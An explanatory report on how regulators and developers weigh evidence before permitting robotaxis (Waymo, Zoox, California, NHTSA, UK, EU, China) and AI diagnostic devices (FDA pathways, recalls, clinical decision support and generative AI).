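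Still, the DMV had good reason to act. Waymo had tried to fix the problem in spring and again in June, and its cars entered work zones three more times after it tightened their operating limits on 6 November. Nobody had yet shown that Waymo was safer than human drivers on freeways overall, and road workers never agreed to be part of the test. The fault also looks fixable, so the lives Waymo may save elsewhere are a weak reason to tolerate it. The order doesn't apply to surface streets, so California keeps most of the benefit that the evidence supports.

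Waymo's record would be a much stronger argument against taking its cars off the road altogether than against withdrawing its permission for freeways. A regulator who took the cars off all roads because of the construction-zone incidents would give up a large reduction in injuries on city streets to remove a risk on freeways. Because that reduction was on city streets, Waymo can't use it to show that it should keep its permission for freeways.

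### Recalls of diagnostic software

*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Patel and colleagues, 2025) found 182 recalls among 950 AI medical devices that the FDA had authorised, involving 60 of the devices. Diagnostic or measurement errors accounted for 109 of the recalls, and delays or loss of function for another 44. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation, which suggests that testing before sale missed many faults that were there from the start.

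Publicly traded companies made about half of the devices but had more than 90% of the recalls. They may have rushed products to market. Their devices may also be in more hospitals, where more people can notice a fault, and large companies may have better systems for collecting complaints. Telling these explanations apart would require the number of patients examined with each device. Many of the devices are scanners or other machines with some AI inside, so a recall may concern a part unrelated to AI.

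Reports of harm are even harder to interpret. In *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025) studied the FDA's adverse event reports for AI devices authorised from 2010 to 2023 and found that fewer than five devices accounted for over 98% of them. This is probably because users of those few devices notice faults more easily or their makers report them more consistently. It is very unlikely that nearly all the other devices worked without error.

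A missed diagnosis rarely leads to a report, because the disease first has to become obvious, perhaps years later and at another hospital. A doctor then has to go back to the earlier image, see that the disease was already visible, and find out that software had cleared it. Even then, the doctor may not see the miss as a malfunction, since IDx-DR missed about 13% of diseased patients in its main trial. US rules require hospitals to report deaths and serious injuries that a device may have caused, but they exempt doctors' offices, where IDx-DR is meant to be used.

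Suppose a retinal program examines 100,000 people with diabetes, 20,000 of whom have retinal disease, and misses 13% of those 20,000, or 2,600 patients. Half of the missed patients are later diagnosed. Doctors check the old photograph in 30% of those cases, connect the miss with the software in 30% of the cases they check, and report a fifth of those. The FDA would then receive about 23 reports. If the program missed twice as many patients, the FDA would receive about 47. Spread over several years and hundreds of clinics, the increase would be easy to overlook, and a campaign encouraging doctors to report problems could produce the same increase.

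False alarms are discovered sooner than missed disease, because the patient usually sees a specialist who finds nothing wrong. Clinics may therefore complain more about unnecessary referrals than about missed disease, even if the misses do more harm. A developer who responds only to complaints might raise the threshold for flagging a patient, which would reduce complaints but increase misses.

Finding missed diagnoses requires a deliberate search. The MASAI trial followed women after screening and counted the cancers that appeared later. A clinic using retinal software could have a specialist read a random sample of the photographs that the software had cleared. If 3% of cleared patients had the disease, a sample of 1,000 would include about 30 of them, and the specialist could find most of these patients within weeks, before they lost any sight.

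## From evidence to permission on the road

Before a robotaxi company releases new software, it has simulation results, test-drive records, crash counts and a list of known faults. None of these alone can show whether the release is safe, so someone has to weigh them together. In the United States, that is mainly the company's job. California also requires a safety argument before driverless cars may carry the public, while the federal government mostly acts after something has gone wrong. Britain and the European Union require official approval before deployment.

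### Building a safety case

Many developers set out their reasoning in a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. The argument starts with a claim and divides it into smaller ones, and the developer supplies evidence for each. A good safety case also includes rebuttals, which are reasons the evidence might not support the claim, and answers each one.

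*Toward a Harmonized Approach* (2025) recommends setting limits on both a car's overall risk and its risk in particular scenarios. A car that drives badly around road crews could still meet the overall limit, but a limit for that scenario would expose the problem. Choosing the limits is partly a value judgement. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) explains that the international standard ISO 21448 lets developers base the limits on human crash statistics, on what comparable systems achieve, or on whether further safety measures are feasible. Two companies can therefore follow the same standard and hold their cars to different limits.

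Suppose a company wants its robotaxis to drive on freeways at night. That goal is too vague to test, so the company claims that one software release may carry passengers, with nobody behind the wheel, on one city's mapped freeways between sunset and sunrise, at up to 65 mph. A made-up safety case for this claim might look like this.

| Supporting claim | Evidence | Rebuttal |
|---|---|---|
| The car sees an unlit obstacle in time to stop | On a track it detected dark dummies 100 metres away, and it needs 75 metres to stop on a dry road | On a wet road it needs 120 metres |
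| It handles other drivers' mistakes as well as an attentive person would | Simulations of night-time freeway crashes | Real drivers at 2 a.m. may be more erratic than simulated ones |
| It stays out of closed lanes | It passed 300 closures with a specialist aboard and entered none | Police and road crews also close lanes in ways it has not met |
| It stops safely if a part fails | Engineers disabled sensors on a track, and the car reached the shoulder | Some stretches have no shoulder |
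| Staff would notice a new problem quickly | Staff can suspend freeway trips within minutes | An incident without a crash may not trigger an alert |

The company can answer a rebuttal with more evidence, a better car or a narrower claim. At 50 mph the car would stop on a wet road in about 74 metres, so a lower speed limit in rain would answer the rebuttal about stopping distance, provided the sensors still work well enough in rain. The stopping distances assume a response time of half a second and braking at 7 metres per second squared on a dry road and 4 on a wet one.

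The rebuttal about closed lanes is harder to answer. By the 3/n rule, cars that have passed 300 closures without entering one could still have an error rate as high as 1%. If the fleet passes 50 closures a night, it could enter a closed lane every other night. To show that this happens less than once a year, the company would need the fleet to pass about 55,000 closures without an entry. It could load the state's schedule of roadworks into the cars' route planner, but the schedule won't include a lane that police closed five minutes ago. The company would have to conclude in its safety case that the evidence doesn't yet support the claim, and keep specialists aboard at night while it gathered more.

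### Waymo's twelve criteria

Waymo described its own safety case in 2023, in a paper by Favaro, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues, *Building a credible case for safety*. Two years later, Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues (2025), in *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk*, explained how the company decides whether to approve a release. Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* (2025) says that the same analysis applies to safety-relevant software updates, new areas and new types of vehicle. It uses twelve criteria:

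| Criterion | What Waymo examines |
|---|---|
| System safety | Hazards from faults, design gaps and foreseeable misuse |
| Cybersecurity | How easily an attacker could get in, and the harm that could follow |
| Verification and validation | Whether the system passes a test for each written requirement |
| Collision avoidance testing | How it compares with a model driver when someone else causes a conflict |
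| Predicted collision risk | Expected crashes per million miles, by severity, against a human benchmark |
| Impeded progress | Improper stops, slowing and stranded cars |
| Rules of the road | Compliance with traffic law |
| Vulnerable road users | Behaviour near pedestrians, cyclists, scooter riders and motorcyclists |
| High-severity assessment | Scenarios likely to cause serious injury, and how often new ones turn up |
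| Conservative severity estimates | Software bugs, each rated by its worst plausible result |
| Risk management | Remaining risks above "very low", with deadlines for resolving them |
| Field safety | Problems that appear in service, and whether to suspend all or part of it |

The list covers more than crashes. "Impeded progress", for example, addresses the excessive caution behind many of the mistakes Waymo's cars make in traffic.

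Senior staff at Waymo combine the results by judgement rather than adding them into a single score. Favarò and colleagues explain that no criterion outranks the others and that a complete numerical sum of the risks isn't yet achievable. A single event can still block a release or restrict a service, and they report that both have happened. Using judgement is defensible here because a formula would need weights that nobody can justify, such as how many blocked ambulances are as bad as one broken leg. But judgement also makes a bad result easier to explain away, so Waymo sets its targets before each evaluation begins.

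Each criterion has a specialist owner who recommends targets and reports on the release. A steering committee of senior leaders reviews the reports and recommends a decision. A Safety Board then decides whether to release the software and how to introduce it. The board can exclude a condition such as dense fog, start with part of the fleet, cap the total mileage, and divide the miles between cities. A mileage cap limits the harm while staff check how the cars are doing. If a release might cause two injury crashes per million miles, a cap of 500,000 miles keeps the expected number to one.

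Favarò and colleagues explain that Waymo compares predicted crashes with a human benchmark, but they don't report how much better than human drivers a release has to be or how any actual release scored. Waymo has explained in other papers how it sets some of its targets. Favarò and colleagues argue that companies and regulators should agree on what to measure before they agree on minimum values. That order is sensible for writing a common standard, but Waymo could still publish the targets it already uses.

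### When a developer judges its own case

The people who approve a release all work for Waymo. Those who write the safety case are independent of the staff whose methods they describe, and another internal reviewer looks for bias. This separation helps, but a delayed launch costs Waymo money, and outsiders can't check a pass mark that the company doesn't publish.

UL 4600, an American standard for the safety of autonomous products, addresses part of this problem. It lists what a safety case should cover and calls for an assessment by people independent of those who built the system. An assessor might find that the developer forgot about flooded roads or relied on an unrealistic simulation. Philip Koopman, who with William Widen warned against relying on average safety, led work on the first edition. The third appeared in 2023. The standard sets no maximum crash rate, so a company can meet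 it without showing that its cars are safer than human drivers. Federal rules don't require companies to follow it.

Outside assessors have weaknesses too. They know the system less well than its engineers do, and the developer usually pays them. Regulators could learn more by asking developers for forecasts and comparing them with what happens. Before opening its freeway service, for example, Waymo could have told regulators how often it expected its cars to enter closed lanes. Within months of the launch, regulators could have checked that forecast against the six entries from 11 to 19 April 2026. Waymo already compares its predictions with its cars' performance internally, so giving regulators the figures would add little work.

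### California's steps

California adopted new rules for automated vehicles on 28 April 2026. According to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), a company must first test with a safety driver, then test without one, and only then apply to deploy its vehicles commercially. Each testing phase requires 50,000 miles for light vehicles and 500,000 for heavy ones. The company must also prepare a structured safety case covering its hardware, software and operations.

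The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) notes that the earlier rules did not require companies to go through these stages. It describes the mileage rule for light vehicles slightly differently, as 50,000 miles with a driver before a company can get a permit for driverless testing or deployment, and mentions no separate requirement for driverless miles in these vehicles.

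The new rules also give the DMV more options when a service goes wrong. Under the old rules, it could only suspend or revoke a permit. When Cruise's cars blocked emergency crews in August 2023, the DMV didn't want to shut the company down, so it negotiated a voluntary cut of half the fleet. It can now limit how many cars a company runs, where and when they drive, how fast, and in what weather, or require a person aboard. A regulator is more likely to act early if it can impose something milder than a ban. In November 2026, the DMV could bar Waymo from freeways while leaving its cars on city streets. A company can ask the DMV to lift a restriction by submitting data on how it has corrected the problem.

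Companies must now report the miles driven by their deployed cars as well as their test cars, which should let outsiders calculate crash rates in California for companies other than Waymo. They must also report cars that get stuck in a traffic lane, which the DMV had previously learned about from news reports and social media.

Two gaps remain in the data. Companies must report hard braking only for cars with a testing permit, although unexpected braking by a large deployed fleet is more likely to cause rear-end crashes. A car also counts as stuck only if someone has to retrieve it or drive it away. During a power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, Waymo's cars stopped 1,593 times for two minutes or more, but they eventually finished their trips. If this happened again, many of the stops might not be reported as stuck cars.

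### What 50,000 miles can show

Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles without a death is 5,500 times the 50,000 miles that California requires. Even for ordinary crashes, 50,000 miles is too few to show that a car is as safe as a human driver. At the human rate of 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles, a car would have an 85% chance of completing 50,000 miles without a recorded crash. A car that crashed ten times as often would still have a 19% chance. A company would need about 900,000 miles without a crash to show that its cars crash no more often than human drivers.

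The requirement is better at exposing frequent mistakes. If a car runs a red light once every 10,000 miles on average, it has a 99% chance of doing so at least once in 50,000 miles. A trained driver can intervene before anyone is hurt, and engineers can study what went wrong. The driving also tests the remote staff, the telephone line for emergency services and the company's record-keeping.

But a mistake that never appears in 50,000 miles could still happen once every 17,000 miles. At that rate, a fleet driving two million miles a week, as Waymo's was in late 2025, would make the mistake about 120 times a week. The mileage is also weaker evidence if the company drives most of it on easy roads or changes the software halfway through. Companies drove more than 9 million test miles in California in the year to November 2025, so the threshold will mostly stop companies that have barely begun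 testing. For other companies, the decision has to rest largely on the safety case and how well the DMV questions it.

### Federal rules and the Zoox exemption

Manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and no federal standard yet covers how well the software must drive. If a vehicle turns out to have a safety defect, NHTSA can seek a recall. *The On-Ramp* (2026), a newsletter from the law firm Venable, reports that the agency will keep relying on this power while it writes standards for automated driving. According to NHTSA's *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026), the agency's contacts with companies over crash reports led to seven recalls and contributed to seven formal investigations between June 2025 and July 2026.

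This system can deal with faults that nobody thought to test for, and it doesn't delay a good product. Its drawback is that the public encounters these faults before the regulator does.

Zoox's robotaxi got closer attention because it has no steering wheel or pedals. Zoox certified in 2022 that the car met federal standards, and NHTSA opened an investigation into whether it did. In August 2025 the agency exempted the cars from the standards for demonstrations and closed the investigation. Zoox had to remove or cover any statement that the cars met all the standards, according to Just Auto. The company also couldn't charge fares.

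On 30 July 2026 NHTSA granted the exemption that Zoox needed for a commercial service. NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Cuts Red Tape to Safely Fast-Track Automated Vehicle Innovation* says the exemption allows up to 2,500 vehicles a year for two years. It covers parts of eight standards, including those on windscreen wipers, rear visibility and brakes. NHTSA granted it because it found the car at least as safe overall as one that meets those standards (NHTSA, 2026). That finding is more about the vehicle than the automated system that drives it. NHTSA's Jonathan Morrison said that "we still want to make sure that the automated driving system will operate appropriately" (Carrier Management, 2026).

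NHTSA therefore attached a condition to the exemption, an initial "operational authorisation" that sets out how Zoox may use the cars. Zoox can ask for wider permission as its system improves, and NHTSA can change the terms if problems appear. Baker Donelson's *NHTSA Signals Flexible Approach to AV Regulation* summarises the conditions. Trained remote assistants must always be available, and the cars may not operate in adverse weather or carry unaccompanied children under eight. Zoox must disclose major software and hardware releases and report monthly on events such as lane departures and traffic citations. NHTSA can order the whole fleet to stop if it finds an imminent danger.

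This approach suits software that changes every few weeks much better than permanent conditions would. However, NHTSA tailors each authorisation to the company, so the public may have no fixed standard for judging whether a wider permission is justified. The agency could reduce this problem by stating in each authorisation what record it expects before it grants a wider one.

NHTSA has this control over Zoox only because the car lacks equipment that federal standards require. Waymo's current cars don't need this approval, according to Transport Topics' *Amazon’s Zoox gets green light to deploy 5,000 robotaxis*. NHTSA is rewriting the equipment standards and says individual exemptions may then become unnecessary. If it finishes that work before it has a standard for driving, it will give up its closest supervision of driverless cars with nothing equivalent to replace it.

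The law firm Hunton notes that, even with the exemption, Zoox needs state permission before it can launch a service, and that California requires more than one permit.

### Testing how a car drives

On 10 March 2026 NHTSA began work on a driving standard that would include the agency's planned tests of behavioural competencies. A three-year, $5 million consortium will gather data for the standards. If it takes the full three years, it will finish in 2029, after Zoox's exemption expires.

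US law requires federal vehicle standards to be objective, and manufacturers must be able to make sure their vehicles comply. These requirements make driving hard to test. Developers could tune their software to a single published layout of cones, but if inspectors improvise scenes and judge the responses, two inspectors may disagree about the same car.

NHTSA could publish a range of lane closures and choose among them on the day of the test. Twenty cone layouts, five lighting conditions and four speeds would give 400 combinations, and a developer would have to prepare for all of them to be sure of passing. Every test would have the same pass criterion, such as staying out of the closed lane without braking harder than a stated limit. NHTSA's (2026) report to Congress describes research that could make such tests cheaper, including augmented reality, which adds virtual objects to a test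 with a real car. The test would still miss closures outside the published range, so a pass could support a safety case but couldn't replace one.

### Approval before use

Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act, the government must authorise a vehicle before it may legally drive itself, and a named company takes responsibility for how it drives. The safety principles, which set the standard of a "careful and competent" driver, will guide authorisation decisions, and the government can later suspend or withdraw an authorisation. The principles aren't in effect yet, but in September 2026 Uber and Wayve, a British developer, launched a service in London that offered what Autonomous Vehicle International called the UK's first autonomous rides. The service presumably runs under the separate arrangements for trials and pilots.

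On 24 June 2026, governments adopted a UN regulation on automated driving systems, meant for countries that approve vehicles before sale, and a matching global technical regulation that also suits countries where manufacturers certify their own vehicles. NHTSA says the United States, China, Japan and Europe voted in favour. The draft global regulation, which NHTSA published in January, required a safety case, a system for managing safety within the company, and monitoring after deployment.

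After a new UN regulation is adopted and governments are formally notified of it, they have six months to object, so this one couldn't take effect before the end of 2026. The global version isn't binding in the United States unless NHTSA turns it into a federal rule.

European Union Regulation 2022/1426 already sets out a procedure for approving fully automated vehicles. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk* (2025) finds that the regulation uses human driving as its baseline and links acceptable risk to the system's operational design domain, while an older UN rule, Regulation 157, doesn't make that link. The link matters because human drivers' crash risk differs so much between types of road.

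China has tied approvals to particular roads. In December 2025 its industry ministry approved two Level 3 cars. One may drive itself at up to 50 km/h in congested traffic on certain expressways in Chongqing, and the other at up to 80 km/h on certain expressways in Beijing. Such narrow permissions require less evidence than permission to drive anywhere, and they limit the harm if the evidence is misleading.

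Approval before use gives some protection to the first people who share the road with a new car. It also gives the regulator leverage, because a company that wants approval has to hand over its evidence. But officials see much the same simulations and test drives as the company, and neither can observe a death rate before launch. Software changes also weaken an approval. Waymo's school-bus fault arrived in an update to a service that was already running, so an earlier approval would not have prevented it unless officials had also examined the update. Even with advance approval, a country therefore still needs crash reports and the power to restrict a service. Regulators that rely on recalls would benefit from seeing a safety case before launch.

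### Moving to a new city or road

California has approved Waymo's service in stages. According to the California Public Utilities Commission's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026), the approved area at first included San Francisco and part of San Mateo County. The DMV added parts of Los Angeles in January 2024, San José in March 2025, and more parts of northern and southern California in November 2025. Each expansion needs the DMV's approval, but Waymo shouldn't have to produce entirely new evidence each time, because some of its earlier evidence still applies.

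| Evidence | New city with similar streets | Freeways in the same city |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising people, vehicles and signs | Mostly carries over, but needs checks on local signs, trams and school buses | Needs new tests, because the car must see farther ahead |
| Simulated conflicts | Carry over if local drivers behave similarly | Need new scenarios at higher speeds |
| Stopping after a fault | Mostly carries over | Needs new tests, because stopping in a lane is more dangerous |
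| Crash record | Supports a forecast, to be checked against a local human benchmark | Supports only a weak forecast, and needs a freeway benchmark |
| Work with police and fire crews | Needs new agreements and training | Needs practice with highway patrols and road crews |

Weather can change the risk even if the software and streets are the same. Favarò and colleagues give the example of two cities with different amounts of rain. Suppose a car has 0.5 crashes per million miles in dry weather and 3 in heavy rain. Its overall rate is 0.55 per million miles in a city where 2% of its miles are in heavy rain, and 0.75, more than a third higher, in a city where 10% are.

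The forecast for the wetter city is also less certain. If the company has driven 50 million miles in the drier city, only a million were in heavy rain, and the rate of 3 comes from three crashes. The true rate in heavy rain could plausibly be from 0.6 to 8.8, which puts the overall rate in the wetter city between about 0.5 and 1.3. The company can deal with this by keeping the cars off the road in heavy rain at first, or by driving more rainy miles with specialists aboard.

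Evidence about injuries can build up quickly after a launch. By Waymo's figures, human drivers would have about 3.8 injury crashes per million miles in the areas it serves. In a new city with the same human crash rate, 800,000 miles without an injury crash would be good evidence that the cars are no worse than human drivers. A hundred cars driving 200 miles a day would cover that distance in 40 days. Even a fleet as good as Waymo's has only a 58% chance of getting that far without an injury crash, so a single injury crash should extend the trial to about 1.3 million miles rather than end it.

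The company should avoid changing too much at once. The DMV's November 2025 approval covered both new areas and a new vehicle, the Ojai. If a company introduces a new vehicle in a new city and crashes increase, it will struggle to tell which change caused the increase. Introducing the vehicle first in a city where the company already operates would make the cause easier to find.

An operator also needs fresh evidence before adding cars in the same city, because some failures affect many cars at once. Ten robotaxis that stop in a power cut are a nuisance, but several hundred can block a fire engine's way across a city. San Diego's transit agency raised this concern in early 2026, citing the San Francisco power cut and warning that Waymo's cars might block its trolley tracks. The California Public Utilities Commission asked Waymo for more information on how it protects riders during disruptions,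 but ruled that driving safety was a matter for the DMV. The DMV had approved the expansion a month before the power cut. It can still respond by limiting the number of cars in San Diego until Waymo shows that they can clear the tracks when the traffic lights fail.

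## From evidence to permission in the clinic

California decides area by area where Waymo may drive, but the FDA authorises diagnostic software for the whole United States. A hospital can then buy the software and use it with patients and scanners unlike any in the developer's tests. Much of the deployment decision therefore falls to the hospital.

### What FDA authorisation establishes

Nearly all AI devices reach the American market through the FDA's 510(k) procedure. The developer must show that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale, called the predicate. The two must have the same intended use, and any technical differences must not raise new kinds of safety questions or make the new device less safe or effective.

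If no suitable predicate exists, the developer of a low- or moderate-risk device can take the De Novo route, which means showing that the device is safe and effective without relying on an older one. IDx-DR took this route in 2018, and makers of later retinal programs could then use it as their predicate. The riskiest devices need premarket approval, which requires the most evidence. According to *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, 668 of the 691 AI devices on the FDA's list up to 2023 came through 510(k), 20 through De Novo and 3 through premarket approval.

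A comparison with a predicate can be good evidence if both devices do the same simple job and the older one has a solid record. But the developer may not have to test the new device on patients' data. *FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence Medical Devices in Orthopaedic Surgery* found that nearly 23% of such devices reported no clinical testing and relied on their similarity to a predicate. When developers do report tests, the samples are often small. Fewer than half of the 691 devices had a published sample size, and the median was 300. If 30 of those 300 patients had the disease and the software detected 27 of them, its true sensitivity could be from about 74% to 97%.

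Developers also want to improve their software after authorisation, and a significant change normally needs a new submission. They can avoid this with a predetermined change control plan, which tells the FDA in advance what the developer may change, how it will test the change and what result the changed software must achieve. For example, the maker of a retinal program authorised for one camera might get permission to add another if the program reaches 85% sensitivity on the new camera's photographs of 1,000 patients. The first plans appeared in 2020, several years before Congress authorised them, according to *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), from the law firm Covington. The plans suit foreseeable changes, but offer little protection against a fault that neither the developer nor the FDA thought to test for.

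### Three devices out of 1,357

For their PLOS Digital Health review, *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026) looked for trials of every AI device the FDA had authorised by 5 December 2025.

| What the researchers found | Devices |
|---|---|
| Authorised by the FDA | 1,357 |
| Linked to a registered trial | 34 |
| Results posted in the trial registry | 12 |
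| Results in a peer-reviewed journal | 12 |
| Evaluated on patient outcomes, such as death or serious illness | 3 |

The researchers describe the 34 trials as prospective, meaning they collect new data instead of using old records, although their breakdown classes four of them as retrospective. Most were small, with 25 enrolling no more than 500 people, and only nine reported results separately for different groups of patients. Radiology had 1,059 devices but only three trials.

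The count of 34 is probably too low. The researchers took trial registration numbers from the summaries that the FDA publishes when it clears a device, so they could easily miss a trial that began later. MASAI, for example, tested software that was already on sale. The researchers also ran an automated search of the medical literature for device names together with words such as "mortality", which would miss papers that call the software something else. They acknowledge that they couldn't open every summary and didn't look systematically for unregistered studies.

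Other counts support this suspicion. Earlier work by Chouffani El Fassi and colleagues found 148 devices with prospective tests and 22 with randomised trials, according to MedTech Dive. *Study: Data lacking for AI-enabled medical devices cleared by FDA* (Hayes, 2025) reported that 505 of 903 devices had some clinical performance study when cleared. The review's title should therefore say that the review found three devices with outcome evidence, not that only three exist. Even if it missed nine out of ten, the true number would be only 30, or about 2% of devices.

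Many devices don't need an outcome trial, so the lack of one isn't always alarming. Software that measures how much blood the heart pumps, for example, replaces a measurement that technicians already make by hand. If it agrees with careful hand measurement, and doctors use the number as they did before, there is little reason to expect patients to do worse. A trial to confirm this would be impractical, because researchers would need about 300,000 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in deaths from 2.0% to 1.9%.

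This reply doesn't work for software that changes who gets treated or who looks at the image. In MASAI, for example, the extra cancers found with AI are not a measure of lives saved. And if a program clears patients and no doctor then examines them, its accuracy on stored scans can't show what happens to the patients whose disease it misses. Evaluations of these devices need to follow patients, even if deaths are too rare to be the main measure.

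Abulibdeh and colleagues propose outcome trials with at least 2,000 patients after clearance. That is more patients than a measuring tool needs, but too few for software meant to reduce deaths. With 1,000 patients in each group and a 2% death rate, a trial could reliably detect only a fall in deaths of about 70%. It would be better to set the size and type of study according to how the software changes care.

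The first Epic sepsis model, one of the review's main examples of failure, reached hospitals without FDA clearance. Its failure is therefore some evidence that software can do badly when the FDA doesn't review it, but gives little reason to think that clearance is too easy.

### Chatbots outside device review

Under a 2016 US law, some software that helps clinicians make decisions does not count as a medical device. FDA's guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), which the agency revised on 6 January and reissued on 29 January, explains the four conditions such software must meet. It must not analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory instrument or a pattern such as a heart trace. It must work from medical information such as symptoms, test results and guidelines. It must give recommendations to a health professional, and it must let that person review the basis for each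 recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

These conditions lead to different answers for programs that may look alike to their users:

| Program | Position in the United States |
|---|---|
| Suggests several diagnoses to a doctor from symptoms and blood tests, and explains why | Outside device review |
| Does the same but gives one diagnosis, because the alternatives are highly improbable | The FDA does not intend to enforce device rules |
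| Also reads the patient's scan or heart trace | A device |
| Has the stated purpose of diagnosing members of the public | Generally a device, though the FDA may choose not to enforce the rules for some low-risk functions |
| Answers questions on any subject, with no stated medical purpose | Unsettled |

The main change of January 2026 is the policy on single recommendations, which applies where only one option is "clinically appropriate". The FDA doesn't define that phrase, as Arnold & Porter's *FDA Cuts Red Tape on Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) points out, so developers will have to judge for themselves whether they qualify. According to the National Law Review, the FDA also stopped treating "time-critical decision making" as enough by itself to make software a device. However, the guidance treats a program that predicts a heart attack or similar event within 24 hours as a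 device.

The FDA commissioner said the agency's revised guidance on clinical decision support software would promote innovation in AI, although the guidance never mentions AI and the FDA didn't ask for public comment first (Gonzalez and Newberger, *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, 2026). Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) describes the FDA as softening its position on single recommendations while keeping the same overall approach. The approach does seem unchanged, since software that reads retinal photographs or mammograms is still a device.

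The other programs are excluded because a professional can check what they recommend. But a developer who meets the four conditions doesn't have to show the FDA how often the program is right or how often doctors catch its errors. A doctor can easily check a recommendation against a guideline that the program quotes, but may find it much harder to check a chatbot's fluent argument for a rare disease, especially with another patient waiting.

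The exclusion doesn't cover software for patients. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) web page says its existing policies still apply to device software for patients and their carers. But whether a program is a device depends on its intended use. A company that offers a general chatbot and says it isn't for diagnosis can argue that the chatbot isn't a medical device, even if many people describe their symptoms to it. These users are also the least able to check its answers, as the trial by Bean and colleagues showed.

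### The FDA's ideas for generative AI

On 18 August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI, meaning models that produce new text, images or other content, and asked for comments by 19 October. The FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* web page says the paper is neither draft nor final guidance and proposes no policy changes. It also leaves open whether the FDA would need new legal powers.

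The FDA suggests rating each function of a device by how independently it acts and how much harm could follow if someone relied on a wrong output. Independence ranges from giving information, to telling someone what to do, to acting under supervision, to acting alone. *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), by Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies with FDA submissions, gives the FDA's examples. Advice can be low risk, such as putting hydrocortisone on a poison ivy rash, or high risk, such as whether to go to hospital with chest pain. Automatically prescribing antibiotics for a confirmed throat infection is less risky than automatically ordering clot-dissolving drugs for a stroke.

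This is more sensible than assuming that all autonomous programs are dangerous and all advisory ones are harmless. The FDA also says that adding "talk to your doctor" doesn't make an instruction less directive. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, the same output may count as riskier when it goes to a patient rather than a doctor, or to a generalist rather than a specialist. But Covington notes that the paper doesn't specify how much evidence each combination would require or how the scales relate to the FDA's existing risk classes.

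The FDA is considering an approach to testing before sale that is "inspired, at a high level, by how human clinicians are evaluated and credentialed" (Axios' *FDA considers assessing AI devices like doctors* (2026)). Developers would first put the finished product, including its safeguards and user interface, through standardised tests. These would cover tasks such as recognising emergencies, asking follow-up questions, calculating doses and giving consistent answers when a question is reworded. Sending everyone to the emergency department would also count as a failure.

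Developers would then check the product under more realistic conditions. This fits the finding by Bean and colleagues that exam scores and simulated patients failed to predict how real people would do with a chatbot. The FDA lists five methods: testing on old patient records, running the software on live cases while hiding its output from clinicians, holding conversations with actors playing patients, having clinicians review real cases, and conducting prospective studies. Not every device would need a prospective study.

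An exam modelled on those for doctors, like a driving test, is weaker evidence about software than about people. Its questions therefore need to cover ordinary cases and strange mistakes as well as medical knowledge. Lenz (2026) points out in *Regulating a Moving Target* that developers need to know what a device with such varied outputs is supposed to do before they can set a pass mark, but the paper doesn't discuss how to write those requirements.

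The most consequential suggestion is that the FDA might accept more uncertainty before a product is sold in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics favours this because a study before launch tests one version on one group of patients and can be very expensive for a small company. Lenz notes that the FDA has suggested similar trade-offs before but has been reluctant to make them.

Relying on monitoring makes sense for errors that users notice quickly, such as a dose that is obviously too high. It is much riskier for missed diagnoses, which users rarely report. A company that wants to rely on monitoring should first have to show that its monitoring would detect them.

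Monitoring is also necessary because a device maker may rent its language model from another company, which can change the model. The FDA asks how device makers would detect such changes. It also suggests that model developers could voluntarily give the agency confidential information about their models, and that device makers could refer to this information in their own applications. The device maker would still have to show that its finished product works.

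Firm rules could take years. Covington notes that the FDA published its first discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and an action plan in 2021, and that the main guidance followed years later. In the meantime, the FDA decides case by case. MedTech Dive reported that no device on the market used generative AI in a regulated way, but Innolitics cites UpDoc, which the FDA cleared in December 2025. Innolitics describes UpDoc as a conversational interface around a fixed protocol, so the two accounts may differ over what counts as using generative AI.

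### Two sets of rules in Europe

In the European Union, diagnostic software needs a CE mark under the Medical Device Regulation. For all but the lowest-risk devices, a notified body, which is an organisation approved by a national government, examines the developer's clinical evidence and quality controls. The developer must also keep collecting evidence after the software goes on sale.

The AI Act adds duties for high-risk systems, which include AI devices that need a notified body's assessment. Developers will have to control the quality of their training data, keep records of how the system operates and design it so that people can oversee it. Hospitals will have to have trained staff oversee the system, monitor how it works, and stop using it if they have reason to think it presents a risk.

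Those duties do not yet apply to medical devices. A law that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the Act's high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The later date applies to AI in products that older EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices. Until then, European hospitals rely on the device rules and any checks they carry out themselves.

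### How a tool can pass nationally and fail locally

Suppose a program looks for collapsed lungs on chest X-rays and moves suspicious ones to the top of the radiologist's list. It finds 92% of cases on X-rays from fixed machines but only 60% on those from portable machines, which staff wheel to the beds of patients too ill to move. Only one case in 20 in the developer's national test came from a portable machine, compared with half the cases at a hospital with a large intensive care unit.

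| | National test | Local hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cases from fixed machines | 95% | 50% |
| Share of cases from portable machines | 5% | 50% |
| Overall sensitivity | 90% | 76% |

A hospital that wants at least 85% sensitivity should not use the software on all its X-rays, even though the software is the same and nobody reported a false result. The problem doesn't show in the national average because so few of the cases came from portable machines.

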